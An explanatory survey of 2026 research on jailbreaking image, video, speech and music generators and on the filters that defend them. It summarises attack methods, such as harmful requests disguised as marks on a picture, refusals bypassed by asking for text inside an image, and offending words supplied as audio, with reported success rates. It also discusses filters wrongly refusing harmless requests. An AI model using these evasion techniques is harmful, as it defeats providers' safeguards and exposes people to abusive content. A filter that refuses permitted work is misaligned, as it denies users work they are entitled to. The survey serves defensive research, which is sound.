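Image-to-video generators animate a picture, usually guided by a short prompt, and can turn marks on the picture into events in the clip. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, tested this with 452 harmful inputs. Of these, 367 were pictures with marks such as arrows, symbols or sketches drawn on them. The other 85 each paired a picture from before a harmful event with one from after it, leaving the generator to supply the event.

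The paper reports attack success rates of 100% on Wan 2.7, 99.6% on Kling 2.6, 81.2% on Hailuo and 74.8% on Veo 3.1. It presents these as failures to reject a request, so the share of videos that were harmful is probably lower. A separate harm score, on a scale of roughly 0 to 10, averaged 7.30 for Wan and 4.79 for Veo.

*VII* (Zheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also disguises harmful requests as visual instructions in a safe picture. The highest success rate it reports on four commercial products (Kling, Veo, Seedance and PixVerse) is 83.5%. When a rival team ran the same attack on the same four product lines in *TempJail* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded only 44% to 57% of the time, depending on the product and the category.

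Lu and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had little incentive to get the most out of a competitor's. Their comparison also covered only four categories. Even so, their figures for VII are well above the 18% to 43% they found for the original text prompts in those categories, so the picture appears to have helped.

The TempJail attack hides the harmful element in an ordinary-looking first frame and describes the movement in mild words. On 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, the prompt collection used in several of the video studies on composition, its average success rate ranged from 59% on Seedance to 66% on PixVerse. These averages are fairly trustworthy because human evaluators and the AI judge, GPT-5.2, agreed on them to within half a percentage point. Success depended heavily on the subject, with rates of 74% to 79% for illegal activities but only 9% to 34% for pornography.

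When Lu and colleagues tried the attack with an undisguised first frame, the average success rate fell to between 29% and 36%. Changing the medium was therefore not enough by itself, and the attack worked much better when the picture looked innocent too. These products apparently check uploaded pictures or the videos made from them.

### Why a picture makes the result more predictable

Apart from any effect on filters, a starting picture can also help an attacker by fixing the setting and the people in advance. A generator working from text alone has to invent these details, and it may produce something milder than the attacker wanted. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Consistency*, call the picture's influence the visual anchoring effect.

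The researchers measured the effect of a starting picture on Wan 2.2, an open video generator, by making 10 videos of each harmful request with a picture and 10 without. Another model described each video in words, and the researchers calculated how far the descriptions were in meaning from the original request and from one another, where 0 means identical. With a picture, the average distance from the request fell from 0.59 to 0.48. Videos of the same request also became much more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.57 to 0.27.

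Their attack, DIVA, puts the scene in the picture and the action in the text. They compared it with the original text prompts and with SceneSplit, the text-only attack that divides a story into scenes. The table gives the success rates on 280 requests per product, as judged by an AI model.

| Product | Original text | SceneSplit | Picture and text (DIVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 47.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
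| Hailuo 2.3 | 42.9% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Sora 2 | 41.4% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

Using the picture worked clearly better than SceneSplit on Grok Imagine and Hailuo. On Sora 2, the difference was 11 requests out of 280, which could easily be chance.

Many of the pictures and texts used in these attacks were harmful on their own. On Wan 2.2, the picture alone led to an unsafe video 53.4% of the time and the text alone 55.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the two together. A good filter on either medium could have stopped a large share of these attacks without analyzing the picture and text together.

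### Turning the picture back into words

Vision-language models tend to have better safety training for text than for images. Hou and colleagues therefore propose having the image editor's own vision-language model reason in words about whether a requested edit would be safe before the editor makes it. The model has to process the picture anyway, so the extra check adds little delay.

The researchers tested the defense on a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit that had no filters and so accepted every request. With the defense, it accepted 66.9% of requests, and the share of seriously harmful edits fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. The researchers describe this as comparable to the leading commercial products. GPT Image 1.5 had a similar acceptance rate on the same images, 70.3%, but only 52.0% of requests to it led to seriously harmful edits.

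In another, smaller test, which mixed harmful and harmless pictures, the same method recognized 75% of the attacks. Without the reasoning step, it recognized only about half, which supports the idea that putting the request into words helps. But the method stopped only a third of the attacks in the main test, fewer than the 75% figure would predict. The smaller test may have used easier pictures or a different cutoff.

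VPA-Guard, Sun and colleagues' defense for video generators, keeps a library of 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of how it works. When a request arrives, VPA-Guard finds the most similar attacks and gives them to the generator as warnings. If an unsafe video still gets through, another model identifies the cause and adds a new entry to the library.

VPA-Guard lowered the attack success rate by an average of 44.2 percentage points, but about 45% of attacks still succeeded. It worked least well against marks that direct the camera. The researchers chose the 42 examples to cover every attack format and type of risk in their test set, so VPA-Guard might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

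Sun and colleagues also measured wrongful refusals. They made 45 harmless requests that used the same kinds of marks, and the four generators refused an average of 12.8% of them, or about 23 out of 180 attempts. They call this low, but a customer who uses arrows and sketches every day might disagree, because about one legitimate request in eight fails.

A filter that accepts both text and pictures doesn't necessarily connect them. Li and colleagues submitted their attack pairs to three publicly available safety models. Llama Guard 3, which checked the text, let 83.1% through; LLaVA Guard, which checked the picture, let through 77.6%; and Llama Guard 4, which checked both together, let through 73.0%. Blocking every pair that either of the first two models flagged would let between 61% and 78% through, depending on how many pairs both models flagged. Llama Guard 4 may therefore have been no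 better than the two separate models used together.

### Harmful writing in a finished picture

Changing the output medium can also get around a refusal. Earlier image generators spelled too badly to produce usable written instructions, but current ones can produce a readable page of text.

In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses to write something will also refuse to draw the same words. They sent 400 harmful requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, asking once for a written answer and once for a picture containing the text. The model complied more often when asked for a picture in all eight categories, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Training a model to refuse in text does not seem to carry over fully to text inside images.

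Plain requests for such pictures still failed most of the time in the main test, which used a stricter measure of success. An AI judge, GPT-5, had to rate the picture at least 4 out of 5 for how severe and usable its content was. Plain requests never succeeded on GPT-Image-2, but they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time on Nano Banana Pro, 9% to 10% on Qwen-Image-2, and 29% to 34% on Seedream 5.0 Lite.

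The team then used an automated attack that disguises the request and varies how the text appears in the picture. It succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time on all four products and needed fewer than three rounds of revision on average. The researchers say their manual checks agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time. A user without such software would presumably succeed less often, but GPT-Image-2's perfect record on plain requests did not carry over to disguised ones.

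The obvious remedy is to extract the text from the finished picture and run it through a text filter. With ordinary layouts, only 9% of the harmful pictures got through. But the generators can also arrange text in ways that people can read and the extraction software can't, and with the most effective arrangement 81% got through. The software was EasyOCR, a free tool from 2020, so a modern vision-language model might do better.

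Filters that classify the whole image were much weaker. One let through 95% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, while another let through 78% and wrongly flagged 7%. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests on seven image generators, though only with English text. A filter that classifies the scene doesn't distinguish a page of instructions on a plain background from any other document.

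### Speech: the words a system hears and the words it speaks

Speech generators face both kinds of cross-modal attack, because some accept sound as well as text and all produce sound. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen and colleagues tried to make five commercial systems say hateful or abusive sentences. All five were based on large audio-language models, and they included GPT-4o-mini-audio, GPT-4o-mini-tts, Gemini 2.5 Live and Qwen-omni-turbo. The researchers tried 1,356 sentences in English and Chinese, 10 times each.

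Without any attack, refusal rates varied widely. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 87.0% of attempts with a set of English comments but only 36.1% with the Chinese sentences. GPT-4o-mini-tts, which is specialized for reading text aloud, refused 42.8% of the English attempts and 0% of the Chinese ones. The researchers suggest that the specialized training weakened the model's safeguards and that safety training relies more on English material.

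The simplest cross-modal attack asks the system to repeat a recording of the whole sentence. This mostly backfired. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 97.9% of the English comments as recordings, more than it refused as text, so it could evidently recognize hateful speech in a recording.

In three other attacks, the attacker supplied only the offending words as sound and typed the rest, so neither input contained the complete sentence, and the system combined them as it spoke. Two more attacks used only text. The attacker broke up or rearranged the sentence so that the system said something less offensive, then edited the recording to restore the original.

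All five attacks lowered refusals considerably, and for each system, at least one attack got it to voice every hate-speech sentence. The two text-only attacks generally worked best because the systems sometimes misrecognized words supplied as audio. But the attacks that used audio produced more natural speech, because the system voiced the whole sentence in one go.

The paper exaggerates some of the improvement. It reports that the text-only attacks reduced refusals from 100% to zero for GPT-4o-mini-tts and Gemini 2.5 Live on a set of 62 sentences. But its own results table shows that GPT-4o-mini-tts refused only 10% of those sentences without an attack.

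### Why checking the accompanying text helped

A platform that hosts recordings, unlike the company that generates them, receives only the sound. It can transcribe a recording and filter the transcript, but Chen and colleagues found that small changes to the sound could disrupt this check. Detectors of synthetic speech also did badly, because the recordings were of such high quality. Even an accurate detector would show only that the speech was synthetic, so it could not distinguish a harmful recording from an audiobook made with the same software.

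The company that runs the generator has an advantage because these models produce text along with their speech. When the researchers filtered that text, they detected between 57% and 93% of the attacks. By that stage, the model has combined the typed and spoken words, so the filter can read the complete sentence. The company also doesn't need to transcribe the recording, a step that small changes to the sound can disrupt.

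This defense is weaker when an attacker generates several innocent fragments and joins them outside the system, because the company's text never contains the final sentence. Some of the attacks the filter missed were probably of this kind. The company could look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, but that would mean checking the customer's history as well as each recording.

### Sound effects: a harmless description of a disturbing sound

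Text-to-audio generators make sounds such as rain, traffic or a crowd, often without words. When there are no words to transcribe, a provider that filters only text can check the user's prompt but not the sound.

*AUTEUR* (2026) tests how far a description can be trusted, using an automated attack that separates each description into the main sound, the situation that explains it, other audible clues, and qualities of the voice such as emotion. The attack generates a sound, has an AI model listen to it, and revises the situation or the voice while keeping the main sound the same. In one example, changing the situation from an attack to an accident was enough to change the text guard's verdict from unsafe to safe, even though the description still asked for the same kind of scream.

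On the open generators AudioLDM and TangoFlux, the text guard accepted about 86% of the final descriptions. The attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on AudioLDM and 79.4% on TangoFlux, so most of the accepted descriptions produced sounds that the judges considered harmful. It succeeded 95.6% of the time on Kling, a commercial product. Look-alike wording, which Huang and colleagues developed for pictures, succeeded 43.1% of the time on AudioLDM and 69.4% on TangoFlux.

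An attack counted as a success only if two AI models agreed that the sound was harmful. One of them also guided the search, so the attack may have exploited its mistakes, as attacks on image generators did with NudeNet. The second model judged the result afterward, which reduces this risk but doesn't replace human listeners. The percentages are consistent with a test of 160 sounds per open generator, 40 in each of four categories, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

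It is also debatable whether all these sounds should count as violations. A scream sounds the same whether the description involves a murderer or a faulty machine, and a horror film needs screams. The text guard may have been right to accept the description of an accident if the policy permits realistic distress in that setting. The experiment does show that a safe description can produce a sound that seems unsafe to someone who hears it without the description. A provider still has to decide whether its policy covers the description or the sound.

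### Songs that sound alike but are spelled differently

Music generators can turn lyrics into a complete song. A provider that wants to stop users from recreating protected songs can use a filter that compares submitted lyrics with a database of known songs. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) examines a way around this filter, which is to replace the lyrics with nonsense that sounds similar. The new words have different spellings and meanings, so a filter that compares text may find little in common with the original.

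The music generator may still respond to the sounds and rhythm of the syllables. If it has memorized the original song, these can be enough for it to reproduce much of the music. The attack exploits a version of the filter-generator gap, since the filter compares spelling while the generator is sensitive to pronunciation.

The researchers started with about 30 songs from the American and Korean charts. They tested sound-alike lyrics in English and Korean, which have very different sound systems, and report average similarity scores between 0.90 and 0.93. Rap and pop songs were the most vulnerable. The results are evidence of memorization in a small set of famous songs, which are more likely to appear many times in training data. A similarity score also doesn't establish whether a result infringes copyright or counts as a copy under a provider's rules.

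A lyrics filter could catch more of these attempts by converting the words to pronunciations before comparing them, but it might also flag parodies and accidental rhymes. Comparing the finished recording with a catalog of protected songs would address the problem more directly, because the policy concerns what the song sounds like.

### AudioGuard: checking the sound and the words

*AudioGuard*, an April 2026 paper by researchers at the University of Illinois, proposes a filter for many of these problems. One part, SoundGuard, analyzes the sound itself for dangerous or distressing noises and for characteristics of the speaker, such as whether the voice belongs to a celebrity. The other part, ContentGuard, transcribes any speech and checks the words. The filter then combines the two results according to the particular service's rules.

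The final step lets the filter enforce rules about combinations. A service might allow a public figure's voice in general but prohibit using it for misinformation. Enforcing that rule requires both a transcript to show what was said and a voice detector to identify the speaker. Keeping the two parts separate also lets a provider change the rules without retraining a single large model to make every kind of decision.

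To test the filter, the researchers compiled a list of audio risks from the policies of more than 20 podcast, messaging, conferencing and streaming platforms. They then built AudioSafetyBench, a set of more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages with over 50 speakers. It includes harmless recordings that might cause false alarms, such as sirens in films and sensitive words in history lessons.

The researchers report that AudioGuard was 15% more accurate than Google's Gemini 3, the best general-purpose model they compared it with, and took about half as long. Speed matters in live conversation, where a long check would interrupt the speaker. But the accuracy figure doesn't separate missed violations from wrongful refusals.

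The test set also favors this kind of filter, because the researchers kept only unsafe recordings that an ordinary transcript filter had failed to flag. This makes AudioSafetyBench useful for finding what transcripts miss, but it can't show how often transcript filters fail in normal use. The same team defined the risks and designed both the test and the defense. They produced the other languages by machine translation and synthetic speech, so these recordings may lack the slang, background noise and accents of real conversations.

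### Voice cloning: when the harm is whose voice it is

Voice-cloning services copy a person's voice from a sample and use it to read new text. Misuse is hard for any content filter to catch because the words can be innocent. "I've lost my phone, please call me on this number" breaks no rule, but a fraudster can use it to deceive someone if it is spoken in their daughter's voice.

Suppose two customers upload the same recording of a woman's voice and ask for the same birthday greeting. One customer is the woman herself, and the other has copied the recording from her social media page. The recording, the text and the finished greeting are the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only these will either refuse the woman or help the impostor. Better analysis of the sound can't solve this, because the files don't show whether the woman agreed to this use of her voice.

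A provider can partly avoid the problem for famous people by keeping a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs has such a block, and SoundGuard's celebrity detection could support one. It makes sense to check the uploaded sample, one of the uses *AudioGuard* describes, because the provider can then stop the clone before anyone uses it. But no provider can list every private person whose voice might be cloned.

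For everyone else, the provider needs evidence of consent from outside the recording. A checkbox where the customer confirms they have permission is weak evidence, since an impostor can tick it too. Asking the speaker to read out an unpredictable sentence gives stronger evidence, because the provider can compare that voice with the sample, and a clip from social media is unlikely to contain the right words. An impostor might still pass by using a clone from a less careful service. An identity check helps in a different way, by connecting the account to a person whom the provider can ban or report.

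Consent checks don't replace content filters, because someone can consent to the use of their voice and then have it read hate speech. The attacks in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* didn't require a cloned voice. Chen and colleagues note that an abuser may prefer one of a company's standard voices, which hides the abuser's identity and can embarrass the company if listeners recognize the voice.

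## Filters that check the output

A disguised prompt works only if the generator still produces the prohibited content, and an output filter can detect that content in the picture however the user worded the request. The same applies to requests split over several edits and to instructions hidden in an uploaded photograph, because they also produce a finished file that the filter can check.

An output filter can also catch violations that the user didn't request. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave an open video generator 130 harmless requests about risky subjects. According to automated labels, 23.8% of the resulting videos contained something harmful, compared with 2.7% of videos from ordinary harmless requests.

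### What a picture can't settle

Many rules depend on facts that a picture doesn't contain. As with a cloned voice, the file doesn't show whether the person agreed to be depicted, and a filter can't recognize most private people. It can estimate only how old someone looks, which may differ from their real age. A realistic picture of a flooded street could be for an emergency drill or a hoax.

Even people who can see a whole image may disagree about what it means. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight people rate 1,500 generated images for five kinds of harm. Agreement was high for sexual content and violence (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 for both) but lower for stereotypes (0.62) and hate speech (0.61). One image they disagreed about showed a rally with British flags. The flag isn't hateful in itself, so the rating depended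 on what the rally seemed to be for.

### How a picture becomes a score

The filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is a simple example of an image classifier. Its developers didn't document it, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the method from the public code. A model called CLIP converts the finished picture into an embedding, x. The filter then compares x with the stored embeddings of 17 prohibited concepts, c₁ to c₁₇:

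similarity(x, cᵢ) = (x · cᵢ) ÷ (|x| × |cᵢ|)

Each concept has its own threshold, tᵢ. If similarity(x, cᵢ) exceeds tᵢ for any of the 17 concepts, the user gets a black image.

The developers had published the concepts only as lists of numbers. Rando and colleagues ran a large list of words through CLIP and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two very closely. All 17 were sexual, so the filter did not check for violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people.

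The filter's scoring method caused other mistakes. The embedding summarizes the whole picture, so a prohibited detail in a crowded scene might not raise the similarity enough to cross a threshold. CLIP had also learned some odd associations. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz.

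This filter does badly on pictures from current commercial products. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it on human-labeled images, it found 73% of the explicit nudity from Leonardo.ai, 11% from DALL·E 3 and 5% from GPT-Image-2. Part of the decline is probably a selection effect, because the DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 images had already passed OpenAI's own filters, which would have removed the most obvious violations.

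### What moving the threshold trades away

Newer classifiers calculate their scores differently, but someone still has to choose a threshold. Lowering it blocks more violations and more permitted pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested Gemini's threshold on 582 images, 216 of which were violations. Judging by the published percentages, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 caught about 22 more violations and wrongly flagged about 69 more images.

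The trade-off is worse in ordinary use, where violations are rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a filter catches 90% of violations but wrongly blocks 2% of permitted pictures. Out of a million pictures, it would correctly block 900 and wrongly block 19,980. This gives a provider a strong reason to set a high threshold for blocking, even though that lets more violations through.

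Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three moderation systems, each at a threshold of 0.5, with their human labels. The images came from five open generators with their external safety filters turned off. Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

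| Category | OpenAI Moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98% / 30% / 0.92 | 65% / 71% / 0.83 | 10% / 20% / 0.50 |
| Violence | 93% / 69% / 0.94 | 94% / 63% / 0.81 | 59% / 37% / 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 93% / 15% / 0.95 | 18% / 65% / 0.71 | 9% / 59% / 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 4% / 4% / 0.49 | 100% / 7% / 0.53 | 22% / 56% / 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5% / 8% / 0.47 | 0% / 0% / 0.49 | 10% / 32% / 0.46 |

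For sexual content, the percentages imply that OpenAI's classifier caught about 56 of 184 violations and wrongly flagged one image. It usually scored violations higher than acceptable images (AUC 0.92), so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, no threshold would help, because all three systems ranked the images no better than chance.

OpenAI's classifier did badly on hate speech because it checks only text for hate, so the researchers had to use its highest score in any other category. The recall figures may also be too low for a provider with a lenient policy, since the researchers counted even mild content as a violation.

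### The same generator with a stricter filter

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested directly how much the threshold matters. They ran the open generator FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation classifier and tried two automated attacks designed to obtain nudity: an older method called Curiosity and their reconstruction of Xu and colleagues' attack. Both attacks learned from their successes against a loose filter, which blocked an image only if its score for sexual content reached 0.85.

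On that system, 13.0% of the images from Curiosity and 8.3% of those from the other attack were violations, as judged by Gemini. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05, both rates fell to zero. Training the attacks on the strict system from the start didn't help them.

This is good evidence for strict filtering because the generator and the attacks stayed the same, so neither can explain the fall. It also fits the high AUC that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for the same classifier. If violations often score below 0.5 but above most harmless images, a threshold of 0.05 will catch many that a higher one misses.

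The stricter filter also gave the attacks less to learn from. The reconstructed attack improves by imitating its successes. While collecting training examples for it, the researchers got 51 violations from 1,444 requests at the loose setting but only three from 1,550 at the strict one, too few for it to improve much.

The output filter may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompt check may also have been stricter. According to the results table, only the output threshold changed, but elsewhere the paper describes the strict setting as applying to both input and output moderation.

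The reconstructed attack had no successes in a test of 75 prompts with five rewrites each, but the filter may still be beatable. If each rewrite produced one image, zero successes in 375 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.8%, or more if the rewrites were similar. The researchers' own attack, RISE, succeeded on an average of 4.75% of prompts at the strict setting. That figure allows three images per prompt and relies on Gemini's classifications, so the share of images that people would call explicit is probably lower.

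The researchers also don't report how many permitted pictures the filter blocked at a threshold of 0.05. This setting blocks any picture that the classifier considers even slightly sexual, which could include beachwear, medical illustrations and classical paintings. The result therefore doesn't show that a commercial product could use it.

### Text filters, image filters and both together

*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of filter by adding them one at a time to Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose built-in filter stayed on throughout. The paper tested two text filters, two image filters and one classifier that checks the prompt and the image together.

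Each filter was tested against seven automated attacks. The table shows the average of the published success rates for each type of filter, combining the results where two filters were of the same type. The "new" columns show results when the attack searched for a fresh prompt each time, and the "reused" column shows results when it sent prompts that had already worked once.

| Filter type | Sexual content, new | Sexual content, reused | Mixed harms, new |
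|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 42% | 79% | 50% |
| Image | 43% | 49% | 66% |
| Text and image together | 31% | 38% | 39% |

Image filters were no better than text filters at stopping new attempts to get sexual content. They were worse than text filters on a broader set of prompts that also included violence and self-harm, probably because they were trained on examples of sexual content and were less able to recognize other kinds of harm.

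Image filters had a clear advantage against reused prompts. A text filter gives the same result for the same prompt every time, so a prompt that passes once will keep passing. The generator makes a different picture each time, so an image filter may block a later picture even if it let the first one through. The combined classifier did best in all three columns.

A separate experiment shows more directly how an image filter can catch what a text filter misses. Wen and colleagues used a language model to produce 10,000 random paraphrases of sexual prompts. With only a text filter, 12.3% of the paraphrases passed and kept enough of their original meaning. Adding an image filter cut this by more than three quarters, to 2.7%, and adding a combined check cut it to 0.4%. Attacks that learn from rejections did much better than these random attempts.

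The exact success rates deserve little weight. The study judged images with NudeNet and Q16, which matched human labels poorly in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests. These detectors may also make the image filters look more effective than they are, because an image that gets past one nudity classifier is more likely to get past another, and the study counts an image that gets past both as a failed attack. Some figures in the paper's text are also 10 points lower than in its results table.

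An old open generator is useful for this comparison because researchers can change one filter and leave everything else alone, which they can't do with a commercial product. The comparison can show that different types of filter catch different things, but not how often a current product fails, because the filters in the study are much simpler than a language model with a written policy.

### Drawings and other unfamiliar pictures

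A classifier that has learned from photographs may fail to recognize the same content in a painting. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested eight classifiers on real images from the web and on AI-generated ones. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on generated ones. NudeNet fell from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. The other filters' decline is therefore at least partly due to their training data, which a provider can fix.

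The researchers found that the mistakes included many artistic images and grids of small pictures. To test whether these features were responsible, they took 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognized and made 153 altered versions, some in the style of an oil painting and others arranged as grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid became finer. The researchers counted a painting as unsafe if the equivalent photograph was, but acknowledged that this is debatable. A provider whose policy permits artistic nudity would count some of these misses as correct decisions.

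Large models did better overall but cost more. GPT-4V had the highest overall F1 score in the study, at 0.709, and checking 1,000 images with it took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. Those prices are now old, but a provider still has to pay to check every image, including the harmless ones.

### Harm in the order of the frames

A filter that judges video frames one at a time can miss a harmful sequence of individually harmless frames. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that if such a filter goes by the highest score of any frame, it must give the same verdict to a clip and to any rearrangement of its frames, even when it checks all of them. A clip of a hand moving toward a hot stove can contain the same frames as a clip of the hand pulling away, so no threshold can separate them.

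A second problem is that a filter that checks only a sample of frames can miss a short harmful stretch. If it checks k of N frames, its chance of checking any part of a harmful stretch d frames long is at most k × d ÷ N. The filter in this study checked 8 of 97 frames, so its chance of catching a six-frame stretch was at most about 49%.

The researchers tested LTX-Video, an open video generator, with a keyword filter and a frame filter of this kind. They used unmodified prompts from T2VSafetyBench that asked for harmful sequences of actions. Over four tries per prompt, 32.7% of the prompts produced a harmful clip that passed both filters. The rate for a single try was 12.5%. About a third of the clips that got through contained an unsafe frame that the filter hadn't sampled. In the rest, every frame passed on its own, so checking more frames wouldn't have helped.

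People noticed the difference that the filter missed. In a study, 110 participants chose to block 70.6% of the clips that had passed the filter, but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled and 5.0% of harmless clips. A detector that takes frame order into account distinguished the original clips from the shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.74, which is better than chance but still wrong for about one pair in four.

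The researchers tested a reconstruction of a common type of filter, not any company's product. A provider may catch more of these clips by giving a video model several frames in order, or by predicting the action from the prompt as TrajShield does.

### The cost of checking video

A five-second clip at 16 frames per second has about 80 frames to check. Some generators now show each part of a video as soon as it is ready, so a filter that waits for the whole video would finish checking only after the user has seen it.

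*Budgeted Safety Verification* measures how many harmful frames the user sees before the filter stops the video. The test used 374 unsafe and 225 harmless requests. Each video had 81 frames, released in seven parts. The video model in the table examines a whole part at once, so it can consider the order of the frames. In the last row, a small detector first reads the generator's internal data and calls the video model only when a part looks suspicious.

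| Output filter | Harmful frames shown per unsafe request | Frames checked per harmless video | Harmless videos stopped | Checking time per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% | 0 s |
| Image classifier, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 0.9% | 2.24 s |
| Image classifier, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% | 4.55 s |
| Video model on every part | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% | 1.85 s |
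| Video model on suspicious parts | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% | 0.56 s |

Checking eight times as many frames with the image classifier helped only a little. The video model was faster and far more effective. Since a video took 13.1 seconds to generate, running the video model on every part would add about 14% to the processing time. Running it only on suspicious parts would add about 4% but let slightly more harmful material through. Checking the same small number of parts at random would have left 37.20 harmful frames, so the savings depend on the small detector accurately flagging suspicious parts.

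This table gives the video model an unfair advantage because that model helped label which frames were harmful. But the ranking held when people labeled 70 complete videos. By their labels, users would have seen 48.6 harmful frames with no filter, 1.2 with the video model checking every part, and 3.1 with the arrangement that needs less compute.

A prompt filter stopped all the harmful videos in the main test, but only because the unsafe requests openly named the harmful content. The researchers then had a language model reword the blocked requests, and 154 of the new versions passed the prompt filter. These produced an average of 14.93 harmful frames. The output filters still reduced that average, the video model to 1.67 and the image classifier, checking 16 frames per second, to 3.69.

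*SafeLens* (2026) also proposes combining fast and slow screening to reduce the computation needed for video moderation. The weakness of stopping a video partway is that the user can try again and see a little more each time. When the streaming test simulated these retries, the number of harmful frames shown rose from 2.53 to 8.28 with the arrangement that uses less computation, and from 0.91 to 2.34 with the video model on every part.

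## Ambiguous rules and wrongful refusals

Suppose a nurse asks an image generator for an anatomical drawing and a filter blocks it. If the provider's policy permits medical illustration, the filter has misapplied a clear rule, and the provider can fix this with better training or a different threshold. But if the policy prohibits "explicit" pictures and doesn't mention medicine, it's unclear whether the drawing is allowed, and the provider has to decide that before a better filter can help.

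When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it clearly prohibited editing uploaded photographs of children. It enforced this rule with a classifier that sorted uploads into realistic adults, realistic children and everything else. In a test with 919 realistic pictures of adults, the classifier recognized 77.6% as adults and put the other 206 or so in the wrong group. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, and acknowledged that it might flag younger-looking adults. If an adult couldn't edit a photo of herself for this reason, the cause was a classifier error rather than an unclear rule.

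*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell when a rule doesn't settle a case. It matched moderation rules from platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok with 2,166 image-text combinations. Experts marked a case as undecided if a missing fact about its audience or purpose could change the outcome. The best of the 10 models tested scored 64.5 out of 100 (the average of its F1 scores for decided and undecided cases). Guessing would score about 50 if the two were equally common. Giving the models explicit rules or prompting them to reason didn't consistently help. These rules are for social media posts, but generators' policies contain similar exceptions, and a filter that doesn't detect that a fact is missing will in effect treat the case as if that fact were known.

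Companies can also disagree about whether an image is unsafe even when they know all the facts. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share that counts as unsafe ranges from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a couple embracing. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that when the policy changes, existing filters often apply a general standard of what is unsafe instead of the new policy. A filter built for one company may therefore refuse pictures that another company's policy permits.

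### Medicine, war, satire and retouching

With medical nudity, the filter usually lacks information about the image's purpose. Many platform policies make exceptions for medical or educational material, so the same picture can be permitted in a nursing course and prohibited elsewhere. A user can state the purpose in the prompt, but the filter can't verify it.

War photography is harder because the usual exception for documentary images doesn't fit a generator well. A news outlet can publish a gruesome photograph because it records a real event. Restoring a damaged photograph preserves that record, but a newly generated image shows an invented event, however serious the user's purpose. OpenAI's 2025 policy generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional work and aimed to prevent photorealistic gore "in certain contexts," which doesn't settle whether a user could generate a realistic battle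 scene for a history lesson. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful and documentary violence were hard to separate, and said it would be more permissive than it had been with DALL·E.

OpenAI originally tried to stop its DALL·E generators from depicting public figures at all, which made satire of a politician a simple case. With 4o image generation, it began to allow depictions of adult public figures, partly to permit satire and political speech, unless the picture broke another rule or the person had opted out. This made more satire possible but replaced a clear rule with a judgment about each picture. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" and religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against. Almost any caricature puts a politician in a made-up and unflattering scene. The list only describes a test category and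 doesn't prove that OpenAI prohibits caricature, but someone writing a filter from it could easily conclude that it does.

Some edits are harmless for one person and degrading for another. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that an AI-edited workplace photograph had removed the visible signs of it, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). BBC Wales tested several AI tools and found that they also removed visible differences from people's pictures. No provider is likely to prohibit skin smoothing, because it is such an ordinary kind of retouching, but a rule against degrading edits would require the filter to determine how the person in the photograph feels about her skin. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 when it warned that some harassment would be apparent only to its target.

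### The Guardian's test of religious dress

In September 2026, Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman crossing a street. She wore a hijab and a long dress in the original, but the altered version showed her with uncovered hair and bare arms. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes her as a private person who had not sought attention. Another member of parliament filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor.

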